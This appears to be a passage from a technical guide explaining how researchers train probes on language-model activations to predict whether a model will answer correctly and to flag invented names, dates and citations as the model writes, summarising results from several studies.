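The training questions should have short, definite answers that a program can grade. The model should get a fair number right and a fair number wrong, since a probe needs examples of both. The set should exclude questions that are easy to get right by luck. One example from Kadavath and colleagues' paper is naming a composite number between 1 and 100, which a model picking at random gets right about three times in four.

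In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested how many questions it takes to train a probe, using six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. About 160 trivia questions were enough for a robust probe, and 2,560 worked as well as the full set of 48,540.

A developer can train one probe on many subjects or a separate probe for each. When Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained separate probes on narrow sets, such as Olympic medals or the birth years of notable people, most of the probes' directions were nearly at right angles to each other, probably because each probe had learned clues specific to its subject. The probe trained on varied trivia carried over best to other subjects, so a broad mix of questions is the better choice for a general assistant.

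The example here is one of their questions: "In which country is the city of Hungerford located?" The figures for it are invented.

### Step 2: Sample several answers to each question

Researchers run the model on the same question many times, with some randomness in its word choice, and grade each answer. For example, 24 of 30 answers might correctly place Hungerford in the United Kingdom.

Kadavath and colleagues also sampled 30 answers per question. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) sampled 50 from small models but only 5 from a larger one, to save money. Fewer samples make the labels noisier. If the model's true success rate on a question is 80%, an estimate from 5 answers is typically off by about 18 percentage points, and one from 30 answers by about 7.

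The grading also needs care, because the probe learns to predict the grader's mistakes as well as the model's. On factual questions, Chen and colleagues accept an answer if its overlap with the reference answer scores above 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. This allows for different phrasing but may also accept some wrong answers.

### Step 3: Label each question

The *graded label* is the share of answers that were correct:

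$$s = \frac{24}{30} = 0.8$$

A *hard label* is 1 or 0. It can come from a majority vote over the samples or from a single answer under greedy decoding, as in the work of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues. Hard labels take little compute, but they give the Hungerford question the same label as one the model always gets right. A single random sample would be worse, since it would mark this question as unknown one time in five.

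The label should match how the product will produce its answers. If the product always gives the greedy answer, the probe should predict whether that answer is right. If the product samples its answers, the graded label is a more natural target.

### Step 4: Save the activation at the last token

Only the last token can draw on the whole question, so *PreMaQ* (2026) uses that position to predict how maintainable a model's code will be before the model writes it.

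"Last token" is ambiguous in a chat model, because a few formatting tokens follow the question to close the user's turn and open the assistant's. Lugoloobi and colleagues tried each of these tokens, found their probes sensitive to the choice, and kept the one that worked best on validation data.

### Step 5: Fit the probe

The probe is the same small classifier as before, $p = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$. Fitting it means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make this quantity small over all $N$ training questions:

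$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[s_i \log p_i + (1-s_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is smallest when each prediction $p_i$ equals the label $s_i$. The last term keeps the weights small. Without it, a probe could memorise its training questions, because an activation has thousands of numbers. Kadavath and colleagues got the effect of graded labels by including multiple copies of each question in the training set, each marked "I know" or "I don't know". The Hungerford question would have had 24 copies marked "I know" and 6 marked "I don't know".

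Imagine an activation with only three numbers, $x = (1.2, -0.5, 0.8)$, and a half-trained probe with $w = (0.9, 0.4, -0.6)$ and $b = 0.2$. Then

$$w \cdot x + b = 1.08 - 0.20 - 0.48 + 0.20 = 0.60, \qquad p = \sigma(0.60) \approx 0.65$$

The label is 0.8, so the prediction is too low by $s - p \approx 0.15$. Training corrects it by moving $w$ along $x$ in proportion to this error. If we ignore the penalty on large weights, one full-sized step gives $w \approx (1.09, 0.32, -0.48)$ and $b \approx 0.35$, which raises the prediction for Hungerford to 0.75. The other questions also change these weights, so training finds the direction that best fits all of them.

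Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues use a simpler method that needs only hard labels. They set $w$ to the difference between the average activation on questions the model got right and the average on questions it got wrong.

### Step 6: Choose the layer on validation data

Researchers can choose a layer by fitting one probe per layer and keeping the one that does best on questions set aside for this purpose. These questions need to be separate from the test questions, because the best of 30 or more probes will look good partly by luck.

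Probes trained on early layers predict success poorly. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models, performance levelled off around the middle layers, and the best layer was usually between the middle and the end. Gottesman and Geva averaged three adjacent layers about three-quarters of the way through the model instead of searching for the best one.

### Step 7: Test on subjects the probe has not seen

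Splitting the questions at random can leak information from the training set into the test set. If LeBron James's birthplace is in the training set and his birth date is in the test set, the probe can do well by memorizing that the model knows about James. Gottesman and Geva therefore put each name in only one of the training, development and test sets. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that this kind of leak inflated the results of Kirin's earlier paper.

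Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also tested their trivia probe on different kinds of question, comparing it with a classifier that uses only the text of the question. The table gives the range of AUROC across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe trained on trivia | Text-only classifier trained on trivia |
|---|---|---|
| New trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 |
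| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 |
| School maths word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 |

On new trivia, the text-only classifier beat the probe for five of the six models. A good score on familiar kinds of question is therefore weak evidence of self-knowledge, because a probe can get one by learning which topics the model is bad at. The next two rows give better evidence, since the probe beat the classifier there for every model. The activations do contain information about the model's own knowledge that carries over from one factual subject to another.

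The probe still misses confident errors. Mistral 7B gave 1892 as the birth year of the writer A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882, and this was among the wrong answers that the probe scored highest. The probe may be tracking how consistently the model answers rather than how accurately, a possibility that needs separate testing.

The main studies made quite different choices along the way:

| | Answers per question | Label | Token | Layer |
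|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 30 | Graded, through copies | Last of the question | Extra output, whole model retrained |
| Gottesman and Geva | About 5 questions per name | Graded, per name | Last of the name | Three, near three-quarters depth |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | 1 | Hard | Last of the question | Best on validation data |
| Lugoloobi and colleagues | 5 or 50 | Both kinds | Best of the formatting tokens | Best on validation data |

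### Internal Confidence, a method without training

Labels require correct answers and a lot of computing. Chen and colleagues do without them by using the model's own judgement. Their prompt asks the model whether it can answer the question accurately and tells it to reply only "Yes" or "No". They don't wait for a reply. Instead they take the scores $z$ that the model assigns to the two words and compute

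$$P(\text{Yes}) = \frac{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{Yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{No}}}}$$

Normally a model produces such scores only after its final layer, but the same conversion works on an activation from any layer. Chen and colleagues calculate $P(\text{Yes})$ at every layer for the last several tokens and combine the results into a weighted average, which they call *Internal Confidence*:

$$IC = \sum_{n}\sum_{\ell} w_n^{\ell}\, P(\text{Yes} \mid x_n^{\ell})$$

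The weights are largest at the last token and last layer and fall off as $e^{-d^2}$, where $d$ is the distance from that token or layer. By this formula, the last layer gets about 72% of the weight, the one before it 27% and the next about 1%. The weights for tokens fall off in the same way.

| AUROC of Internal Confidence | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science (SciQ) | Maths (GSM8K) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3, 3.8B | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
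| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, 14B | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

These scores are modest. On average, Internal Confidence beat the other measures that work before the model answers, although for Phi-3 it only tied with the plain $P(\text{Yes})$ at the last token and layer. The maths results are the least convincing. One of the other measures adds up how improbable each word of the question is according to the model, so it grows with the question's length. It scored 0.64, 0.66 and 0.66 on the same maths problems, much higher than Internal Confidence for Phi-3 and about the same for the other two models.

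The main advantage of Internal Confidence is speed. It took 0.3 seconds per question with Qwen2.5 on maths problems. The eight methods that examine finished answers took between 10 and 181 seconds, and only one was more accurate. The trade-off is less favourable on factual questions, since the best of those methods scored 0.78 on trivia and 0.72 on science.

Self-evaluation can also be worse than chance. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around popular misconceptions, the plain $P(\text{Yes})$ had an AUROC of 0.40 for Phi-3 and 0.43 for Llama, so the models tended to give "Yes" a higher probability on questions they got wrong than on those they got right. Chen and colleagues raised the scores to 0.56 and 0.63 by centring the weights on a different layer, but they needed 100 labelled questions to find that layer.

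### Rewording and model size

A probe used in a real product has to cope with varied wording. *Factual Self-Awareness in Language Models* tests this on Gemma 2 2B, with a probe trained on plain statements such as "The director of the movie Inception is". The probe was right 82% of the time, compared with 51% for always guessing the more common label. Its accuracy fell to 80% when the film's title was in single quotation marks, to 79% when an unrelated sentence about a cat was added, and to 76% when a question came before the statement.

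The largest drop, to 65%, came from placing a few other facts about the same name before the statement. A few facts about different names caused a much smaller drop, to 75%. This is a concern for chatbots because people often ask several questions in a row about the same thing.

This study counts a fact as known if most of the tokens in the correct answer rank among the model's top 500 predictions, and as forgotten if most fall in the bottom 30% of the vocabulary. A fact can therefore count as known even if the model ranks the right name 400th and will almost certainly say something else. The probe separates facts the model has some trace of from facts it has almost no trace of, which is probably easier than separating right answers from wrong ones.

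The same study reports, based on the Pythia family, that larger models encode the signal better. But the probe's AUROC hardly changed across the three larger models, at 0.84 for 1.4 billion parameters, 0.86 for 6.9 billion and 0.85 for 12 billion. Only the 70-million-parameter model was clearly worse, at 0.55. The probe's gain in accuracy over guessing the more common label did rise across the same three models, from 3 points to 8 and then 12. However, the labels were also more evenly balanced in the larger models, which leaves more room for a gain in accuracy but does not affect AUROC.

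Model size may help more when a probe has to work on unfamiliar subjects. Kadavath and colleagues found that P(IK) carried over to new tasks better in larger models. Among the models Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested, the 70-billion-parameter Llama had the most consistent direction across subjects.

### Moving a probe between languages

In *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025) trained a probe for each language at each layer of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1. Their main test consists of question pairs in eight languages, including English, Chinese, Khmer and Lao. One such pair is "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" and "When did Google release ChatGPT?". The second question has a false premise, which the probe has to detect. Other tests use invented names and true or false statements.

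These labels are the same for every model, whatever it knows. A high score shows that the model represents something as false or made up, which is related to its knowledge boundary but differs from predicting its own mistakes.

In Qwen2.5-7B, probes transferred between languages worst at the 3rd layer and best at the 19th. Early layers seem to handle each language separately, while middle and upper-middle layers represent meaning in a form that languages share more. Even at the best layer, a probe trained on English was 89% accurate in English but 79% accurate in Khmer. Probes trained on Khmer lost much less accuracy on other languages.

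Much of the loss comes from a constant offset between languages. Xiao and colleagues corrected for it by shifting each activation in the new language by the difference between the two languages' averages:

$$x' = x + (\mu_{\text{probe's language}} - \mu_{\text{new language}})$$

This recovered much of the lost accuracy, and a full linear map between the two languages, fitted on translated pairs of questions, recovered nearly all of it. For Qwen2.5-14B, the best results in Khmer (88%) came from mapping Khmer activations into Malay and using the Malay probe. A developer could therefore train a probe in a language with many labelled questions and use it in one with few, if some translations are available.

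Xiao and colleagues also found that models make poor use of this information. Qwen2.5-7B handled only 20% of the Vietnamese false-premise questions correctly, but 44% when the prompt warned that the premise might be false. The comparison included only questions with false premises, so it doesn't show how often the warning would make the model doubt a sound question.

### From facts to skills

Solving a maths problem or writing a program depends less on stored facts and more on a series of steps that can go wrong. A probe trained on facts carries over unevenly. Kadavath and colleagues compared P(IK) trained on trivia alone with P(IK) trained on trivia and three other tasks:

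| AUROC of P(IK), 52B model | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Python functions | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Maths word problems (in neither training set) | 0.62 | 0.75 |

Training a probe on one skill helps it a good deal with that skill and somewhat with a related one. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia probe did even worse on the same set of word problems, at 0.50 to 0.60, and training it on more trivia questions did not help. But their probes trained on each kind of question, including word problems, did reasonably well on that kind. The signal for maths therefore exists but lies along a different direction, so a developer has to train a new probe on maths questions.

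Lugoloobi and colleagues trained such probes for several models. On maths problems, their probes for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 0.84 at predicting whether greedy answers would be correct, while a baseline that used only the words in the problem scored 0.64. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, the probes predicted whether at least one of five attempts would succeed. They scored between 0.67 and 0.91 depending on the model, and the word-based baseline scored between 0.64 and 0.86. These ranges are close enough that the coding probes may mostly recognise kinds of problem that the model often fails.

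Longer reasoning makes prediction harder. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, has three settings for reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Maths problems solved | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 87% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91% | 0.70 |
| High | 92% | 0.64 |

A non-linear probe recovered some of the loss at high effort (0.76), but it did much worse than the linear probe at predicting graded labels, so it is not a dependable fix. The loss at high effort is a serious limitation because leading models now reason at length before they reply.

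Lugoloobi and colleagues attribute the problem to what the activations represent. On competition problems with difficulty ratings based on real students' performance, probes recovered the human ratings with rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87, but recovered the model's own success rate with correlations of only 0.40 to 0.64. As effort rises, the model solves more of the problems that people find hard, so human difficulty predicts its failures less well. A simpler contributing cause may be that the result depends on a long stretch of reasoning the model has not yet written.

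### Reading the signal during the reasoning

If the outcome depends on the reasoning, it makes sense to read the activations after the reasoning has begun. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes on a 32-billion-parameter model reached an AUROC above 0.9 on AIME, a hard mathematics competition. But these probes judge intermediate answers the model has already reached, which is a different task from predicting success before it answers.

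Kirin tested whether a probe could predict success before the model had stated an answer. The model was Ouro-RLTT, which runs the same layers four times for each token, and the task was a set of synthetic logic puzzles. Kirin first cut each response just before its final-answer line, but 56% of the responses had already stated the correct conclusion by then. The next test used only the first 48 tokens of reasoning and excluded responses that had already given an answer. The probe scored 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities of the words the model had chosen.

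A probe may predict failure by detecting that a question is hard, without detecting anything about the model's attempt. On a second set of 1,164 questions, simple facts about the question combined with the word probabilities predicted success about as well as the probe. Kirin then compared right and wrong attempts at the same question, which holds difficulty constant. The probe scored the right attempt higher 74% of the time, so it also detects something about the attempt. That figure comes from only 73 pairs in the first set, but a second set gave the same result. A language model trained to judge the visible text did about as well as the probe, which suggests that much of the information is in the text itself.

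Predicting that an attempt is likely to fail doesn't mean the model can fix it. In *What Am I Missing?*, Luo, Dahan and Zhu (2026) had Qwen3 models pause during maths problems and write a question about their own reasoning. A probe on the activations before and after that question predicted the rate of correct answers. When the predicted rate was low, a second copy of the model answered the question and the first rewrote the doubtful step. These interventions were as likely to spoil a correct solution as to fix a wrong one.

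### Predicting whether an agent will fail

Agents are models that carry out a task over many rounds, for example by searching, clicking or running code. A reliable early warning of failure would be valuable because an agent can waste a lot of computing on a run that will fail.

*Doomed from the Start* (2026) trains probes on small models in two simulated settings, TextCraft, where an agent crafts items, and WebShop, where it shops online. In TextCraft, probes on two Qwen models had AUROCs of 0.86 and 0.81 after the first round. In WebShop, the AUROC for one of those models rose from 0.59 to 0.90 by the third round, while the AUROC for a Llama model was near chance early on. The probes read activations after the model has produced its output for the round, so even their first-round predictions are not based on the task alone.

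Success seems harder to predict on longer tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) applies measures of uncertainty to agents that search for information over many steps. These measures were of limited use halfway through a run and clearly separated successful runs from failed ones only near the end. Agents often abandon one line of search for another, so low confidence in the middle of a run may only mean that the agent is about to change course.

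Task difficulty is a rival explanation here too. A probe may score well across many tasks by detecting which ones are too hard for the agent, yet be unable to tell a good run from a bad one on the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a suitable test. The test uses activations after 1, 3, 5 and 10 turns, puts all runs of a task in either the training or the test data, and calculates AUROC among runs of the same task. A probe that fails this test could still save compute by stopping attempts at tasks beyond the agent's ability, but it wouldn't help decide which of several attempts at the same task to continue.

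## Flagging invented details while the answer is being written

A probe that runs before the answer gives one number for the whole question, which is enough when the answer is short. But a request for a biography or the background to a court case can produce dozens of names, dates and citations, most of them true and a few invented. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, counted about 64 checkable details in the average long answer from Google's Gemma 3 12B. If a probe predicts that 95% of them will be right, the reader still doesn't know which ones, about three in all, are wrong.

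Existing fact-checking systems split a finished text into separate claims and search the web for evidence on each one. One sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches, so the process is too slow to run while the model writes.

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, instead trained a probe that scores every token as the model produces it. They target invented details such as names, dates, quantities and references, rather than false claims in general, because a claim often isn't complete until the sentence ends, while a detail occupies particular tokens and can be flagged as soon as it appears.

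### Labelling the details

Training requires long answers that contain many true details and many invented ones. Obeso and colleagues started with LongFact, a set of 2,280 factual requests, and built a second set about ten times as large. The new set covers biographies, landmark US court cases, research questions that call for references, and narrow topics in science, law and history. Less famous court cases were of little use because the models often declined to answer, which left nothing to label. Every request asked for as many specific names, numbers and dates as possible, so these answers are probably denser in details than ordinary chat.

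Claude 4 Sonnet then picked out the details in each answer, searched the web and labelled each one "Supported", "Not Supported" or "Insufficient Information". A real name used in the wrong context counts as unsupported. Obeso and colleagues treat the last two labels alike, so a true but obscure fact counts as invented if the search fails to confirm it.

The labelling model sometimes hallucinated details that were not in the answer, so the researchers discarded any that they could not match to the text. Labelling cost about $0.70 per answer, or roughly $15,000 for the 22,000 long answers in the main training set.

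Two checks show how noisy the labels are. A person independently looked up 50 of the details and agreed with Claude on 84% of them, though with so few items the true rate could be anywhere from about 70% to just over 90%. Obeso and colleagues also planted 904 errors in 100 reworded Wikipedia passages. The labelling process caught 729 of them, a recall of 80.6%, and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unaltered details. All the planted errors it missed were details it never picked out for checking.

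Labels on real answers may be less accurate, since facts from Wikipedia are easier to look up. Labeling errors limit what any score in the study can show, because even a perfect probe would disagree with some of the labels, and some of its apparent false alarms would be real errors that the labels missed.

### One score per token

The probe is the same small classifier that predicts success in advance, but it runs at every token of the answer. It reads the activation 95% of the way through the model's layers and gives each token $i$ a score $p_i$, the estimated probability that the token belongs to an invented detail. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. A detail's score is the highest score of any token in it.

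Obeso and colleagues could have trained the probe to give a high score to every token in an invented detail. But in "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong, and the probe has no reason to react to "born". Their loss therefore has two parts:

$$L_{\text{probe}} = (1-\omega)\sum_{i} c_i\,\text{BCE}(y_i, p_i) + \omega \sum_{s}\text{BCE}\big(y_s, \max_{i \in s} p_i\big)$$

BCE is binary cross-entropy, the loss used to train an ordinary probe. The label $y$ is 1 for invented and 0 otherwise. The first sum runs over tokens, with a weight $c_i$ of 10 inside a labelled detail and 1 elsewhere. The second runs over details $s$ and uses only the highest token score in each. As $\omega$ rises from 0 to 1 during training, the probe shifts from learning from every token to learning from the highest-scoring token in each detail.

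Suppose the year is invented and the tokens "born", "in", "20" and "02" score 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9. Before weighting, their penalties in the first sum are 2.3, 2.3, 1.6 and 0.1, so nearly all of the penalty comes from words that contain no error. The second sum adds only 0.1, because one token in the detail already scores high. If the year is correct, the same 0.9 adds 2.3 to the second sum, so the probe has to give every token of a true detail a low score.

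An optional *adapter* improves detection. It is a small set of extra weights, of a type called LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which the researchers insert into the layers below the probe and train along with it. The adapter can make the activations easier to read, but it also changes what the model writes. To limit this, they add a penalty:

$$L_{\text{total}} = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{probe}} + \lambda L_{\text{KL}}$$

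$L_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the adapted model's next-token probabilities differ from the original's. Tests on Llama 3.1 8B show the trade-off. The win rate is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the adapted model's replies to the original's, and MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Probe on Llama 3.1 8B | Divergence | Win rate | MMLU | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
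| Linear, no adapter | 0 | 50.0% | 70.9% | 0.854 |
| Adapter, no penalty | 0.105 | 35.9% | 63.4% | 0.894 |
| Adapter, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.005 | 52.8% | 71.2% | 0.890 |

With the penalty at 0.5, the adapter keeps nearly all of its gain in detection and does no measurable harm to the model. The main results below, however, come from adapters with a different, much lighter penalty based on ordinary next-word prediction. Those adapters cut the 8B model's win rate to 34.4%, so a product would need the stronger penalty and would probably score slightly lower on detection than the results below.

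### Comparison with semantic entropy

The best-known rival method is *semantic entropy*, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, propose as a way to catch arbitrary errors. It measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning when it answers repeatedly. To apply it to a long text, Obeso and colleagues cut the text just before a detail, had the model write ten continuations, and used GPT-4.1 to group the ones that mean the same thing. If $p_c$ is the share of continuations in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

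$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

Suppose a biography has reached "She was born in". If all ten continuations name the same town, $H$ is 0. If six name one town, three another and one a third, $H$ is 0.90. If all ten differ, $H$ is 2.30, and high values like this suggest that the town is a guess.

The method is slow, because every detail needs ten continuations, and it can't catch confident errors, because they don't vary. Long text probably adds another difficulty, because ten different continuations of "Her novels include" might all be true.

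The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B:

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers (LongFact) | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers (HealthBench) | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems (MATH) | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The medical result is the most encouraging because the training data did not include HealthBench. The trivia scores overstate how well the probe works, because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five. The maths result is surprising because the probe was trained on names and dates, and it suggests that the probe detects something broader than invented details.

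For short answers, simpler methods can do as well as a linear probe. On Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy matched the probe on maths, and the spread of next-token probabilities beat it on trivia, 0.94 to 0.92. The probe's advantage is largest in long text, and it depends on training with long examples. On long answers, probes trained only on trivia scored about 0.10 lower than those trained on long examples, no matter how many trivia questions were used.

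### What a 10% false alarm rate means

With the threshold set to flag 10% of true details, the adapter probes catch about 70% of invented ones in long answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 details and 5% of them are invented:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| True | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The probe catches 35 invented details, misses 15 and raises 95 false alarms, so only 27% of its 130 flags are correct. An answer with 64 details would have about two correct flags, six false ones and one unflagged invention.

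The balance between correct flags and false alarms depends heavily on how often the model invents details. If 20% of the details were invented, the same probe would catch 140 and raise 80 false alarms, so most flags would be right. As models invent fewer details, a fixed false alarm rate makes a larger share of the flags wrong. If 5% were invented, the false alarm rate would have to fall below about 3.7%, with no loss of recall, for correct flags to outnumber false ones.

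### Stopping the answer

Obeso and colleagues tried using the score to stop an answer in progress. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions with short answers, the system halted as soon as any token scored above a threshold and replied that it did not know. They report how many questions each model attempted and how many of those attempts were right. Converted to answers per 100 questions, at a threshold of 0.5, their results are:

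| | Right, without halting | Right, with halting | Wrong, without halting | Wrong, with halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.2 | 9.6 | 54.9 | 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 5.5 | 2.9 | 24.0 | 4.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.4 | 2.1 | 54.4 | 7.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0 | 1.1 | 8.1 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.4 | 1.3 | 75.0 | 9.9 |

Halting removed more than 80% of the wrong answers in every model. It also removed between 46% (Llama 3.1 8B) and 71% (Qwen) of the right ones, and half of the answers Llama 3.3 70B still gave were wrong. Obeso and colleagues consider this loss of right answers too high for practical use. A different threshold would change how many right and wrong answers halting removes, but not how well the probe ranks them.

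Halting is even less suitable for long answers. If each true detail independently had a 10% chance of triggering a false alarm, an answer with 64 true details would finish only about once in 850 attempts.

Correcting the flagged detail is more promising. Prasad and colleagues, at the interpretability company Goodfire, use one probe to find where each detail begins and ends and another to detect whether it is invented. When the second probe flags a detail, Gemma 3 12B decides in a separate context whether to keep, retract or correct it, and can then continue from the corrected text. This method cut hallucinations by roughly 30% without further training, and they then used probe scores as training rewards. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search both labelled the training data and graded the results, so any systematic mistakes would affect both.

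The judging probe had an AUROC of 0.94 in validation, where Gemini had already marked the details. On live text, where the first probe had to find the details, the system caught 56% of the invented ones, and 85% of its flags were correct. The 85% is much higher than the 27% in the worked example, but it depends on how often Gemma invents details as well as on the probe.

### Whose knowledge the probe reads

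Obeso and colleagues trained an adapter probe on each of five models and ran it on text that the other four had written. The AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on the model's own text, which makes it less certain that the probe detects a model's awareness that it is guessing.

When Llama reads a biography that Gemma wrote, Llama's activations can reflect only how well each detail fits what Llama has learned, not what happened inside Gemma. So the probe may measure how plausible each detail is to a well-informed reader, and it may do the same when a model reads its own writing.

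Other results fit this explanation. Probes on larger models did better on every model's text, perhaps because those models have more knowledge to check it against, although their larger adapters may also have helped. Every probe also did better on text from smaller models, probably because text from larger models contains more true facts that a smaller model has not learned and so cannot tell from inventions.

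Plausibility and self-knowledge overlap, though. A model writing a sentence that fits poorly with what it has learned is a sign that it lacks the fact. Models also train on much of the same text, so they are likely to share gaps. *HACK* (2025) provides evidence for a signal specific to the model that wrote the answer. It studies hallucinations on questions where the model does have the right knowledge. Different models go wrong on different questions of this kind, and a probe was less effective at detecting a model's hallucinations when its training examples were not specific to that model.

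The plausibility account has a practical advantage, because a developer can monitor a closed model by passing its text through an open one. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) do this in *Grounding Probes* for answers based on supplied documents. An "observer" model reads the documents, the question and the finished answer, and a linear probe on the observer's averaged activations estimates whether the answer contains anything the documents do not support. One such probe reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on the observer, on text from six models. Leaving one model's text out of the training data lowered the AUROC by only about 0.02.

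Asking the observer directly did worse, by at least 0.166 for each of the four observers tested, so the activations held information that the observer's yes-or-no judgement did not reflect. But the task is to compare an answer with documents, which requires no self-knowledge from the writer. The method also gives one score for the whole answer, so it cannot show which detail is wrong.

Neither kind of monitor offers much protection against an error that the reading model shares, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago.

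### Later detectors and use in products

Before Obeso and colleagues' work on token-level detection, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues trained token-level probes to find unsupported passages in text based on a source (*Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*). The probes worked well on the kind of text they were trained on but poorly on other tasks, and training on errors that people had edited in did not make them good at detecting the model's own errors. That is a good reason to train on errors that models make naturally, despite the cost of labelling them.

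A more complex probe might find patterns that a linear one misses. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network, using the data that Obeso and colleagues released. On long answers from Qwen2.5 7B, AUROC rose from 0.90 to 0.95, but recall at a 10% false alarm rate rose only from 69% to 70%. On medical answers, the linear probe had the higher AUROC. The size of the gain is uncertain because the paper prints identical figures for AUROC and accuracy in every row, though these are different measures.

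Other detectors read only the text. Min, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, trained small separate models to mark faulty tokens in finished maths solutions. They measured performance by F1, which combines the share of faulty tokens found with the share of flags that are correct. Their 0.6-billion-parameter detector scored 64, compared with 55 for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, on the same problems. An 8-billion-parameter version of the detector scored only 65.

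Invented details in biographies seem harder for text-only systems to detect. *Enoki* (2026) tests detectors on HalluEntity, which contains 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5, with each detail labeled. Its best system, which extracts and verifies facts with a 120-billion-parameter model, had an AUROC of 0.80. GPT-5.2 scored 0.78 when prompted, and smaller trained detectors scored between 0.63 and 0.72. These figures aren't directly comparable with the probes' scores on LongFact, because the texts and labels differ.

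An early error in a long chain of reasoning can affect everything that follows, even if later steps look sound on their own. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) therefore tracks two scores as the model reasons, one for the current step and one for whether the reasoning so far rests on something false. The approach also extends to models that describe pictures. NVIDIA's *UniProbe* reads these models' activations and attention, and reduces mentions of objects that are not there by up to 55% while taking 6% longer.

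The closest documented product feature works on text instead of activations. vLLM's *Token-Level Truth* describes HaluGate, a detector built for the router of vLLM, an open-source system for running language models. HaluGate compares an answer with data the model has just retrieved. If a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower was built in 1887–1889 and the model writes 1950, HaluGate marks "1950" and can add a warning or block the reply. Its token detector alone misses nearly half of hallucinations, and a third of its flags are wrong, so another model checks each flag against the retrieved data. The full check typically adds 76 milliseconds. Without retrieved data, HaluGate cannot check facts, so it labels the answer as unverified.

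According to the AI engineering podcast Latent Space, the Japanese company Rakuten uses token-level probes on a model's activations in production, to stop private customer data from reaching outside providers rather than to flag invented details.

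## Checking what the internal signal measures

Obeso and colleagues found that their probes for invented details worked almost as well on other models' text. They conclude that the probes mostly capture features of factual text that all models share. A high score therefore doesn't show that a probe measures a model's knowledge of itself.

Probes that predict success before the answer raise the same doubt. Training finds whatever in the activations best separates right answers from wrong ones, and several things could do that:

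| What the probe may detect | What should follow | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: whether the answer is correct | The probe catches even errors the model is sure of, on any subject | Score it on confident errors and on subjects absent from its training |
| Recall: how strongly the model draws on stored associations with the name | It catches pure guesses but misses errors like placing Obama's birth in Chicago | Sort errors by how much each one depends on the name |
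| Consistency: how firmly the model settles on one answer | It misses wrong answers that the model always repeats | Sample many answers and score the repeated errors separately |
| Surface features: the topic of the question, or the length and format of the answer | A classifier that sees only the text does just as well | Train such a classifier and compare |

More than one of these explanations can be true. A model usually recalls a correct answer strongly and repeats it when asked again, and it does better on some topics than on others. All four explanations therefore predict that the probe will score well on an ordinary test, but each predicts that it will miss different errors.

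### Clues in the question

Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, measured how well the question alone predicts whether LLaMA-3-8B will answer correctly. They used sBERT, a text encoder with 22.7 million parameters that has no access to LLaMA and is too small to hold many facts. Its AUROC still ranged from 0.67 to 0.83 across six sets of questions.

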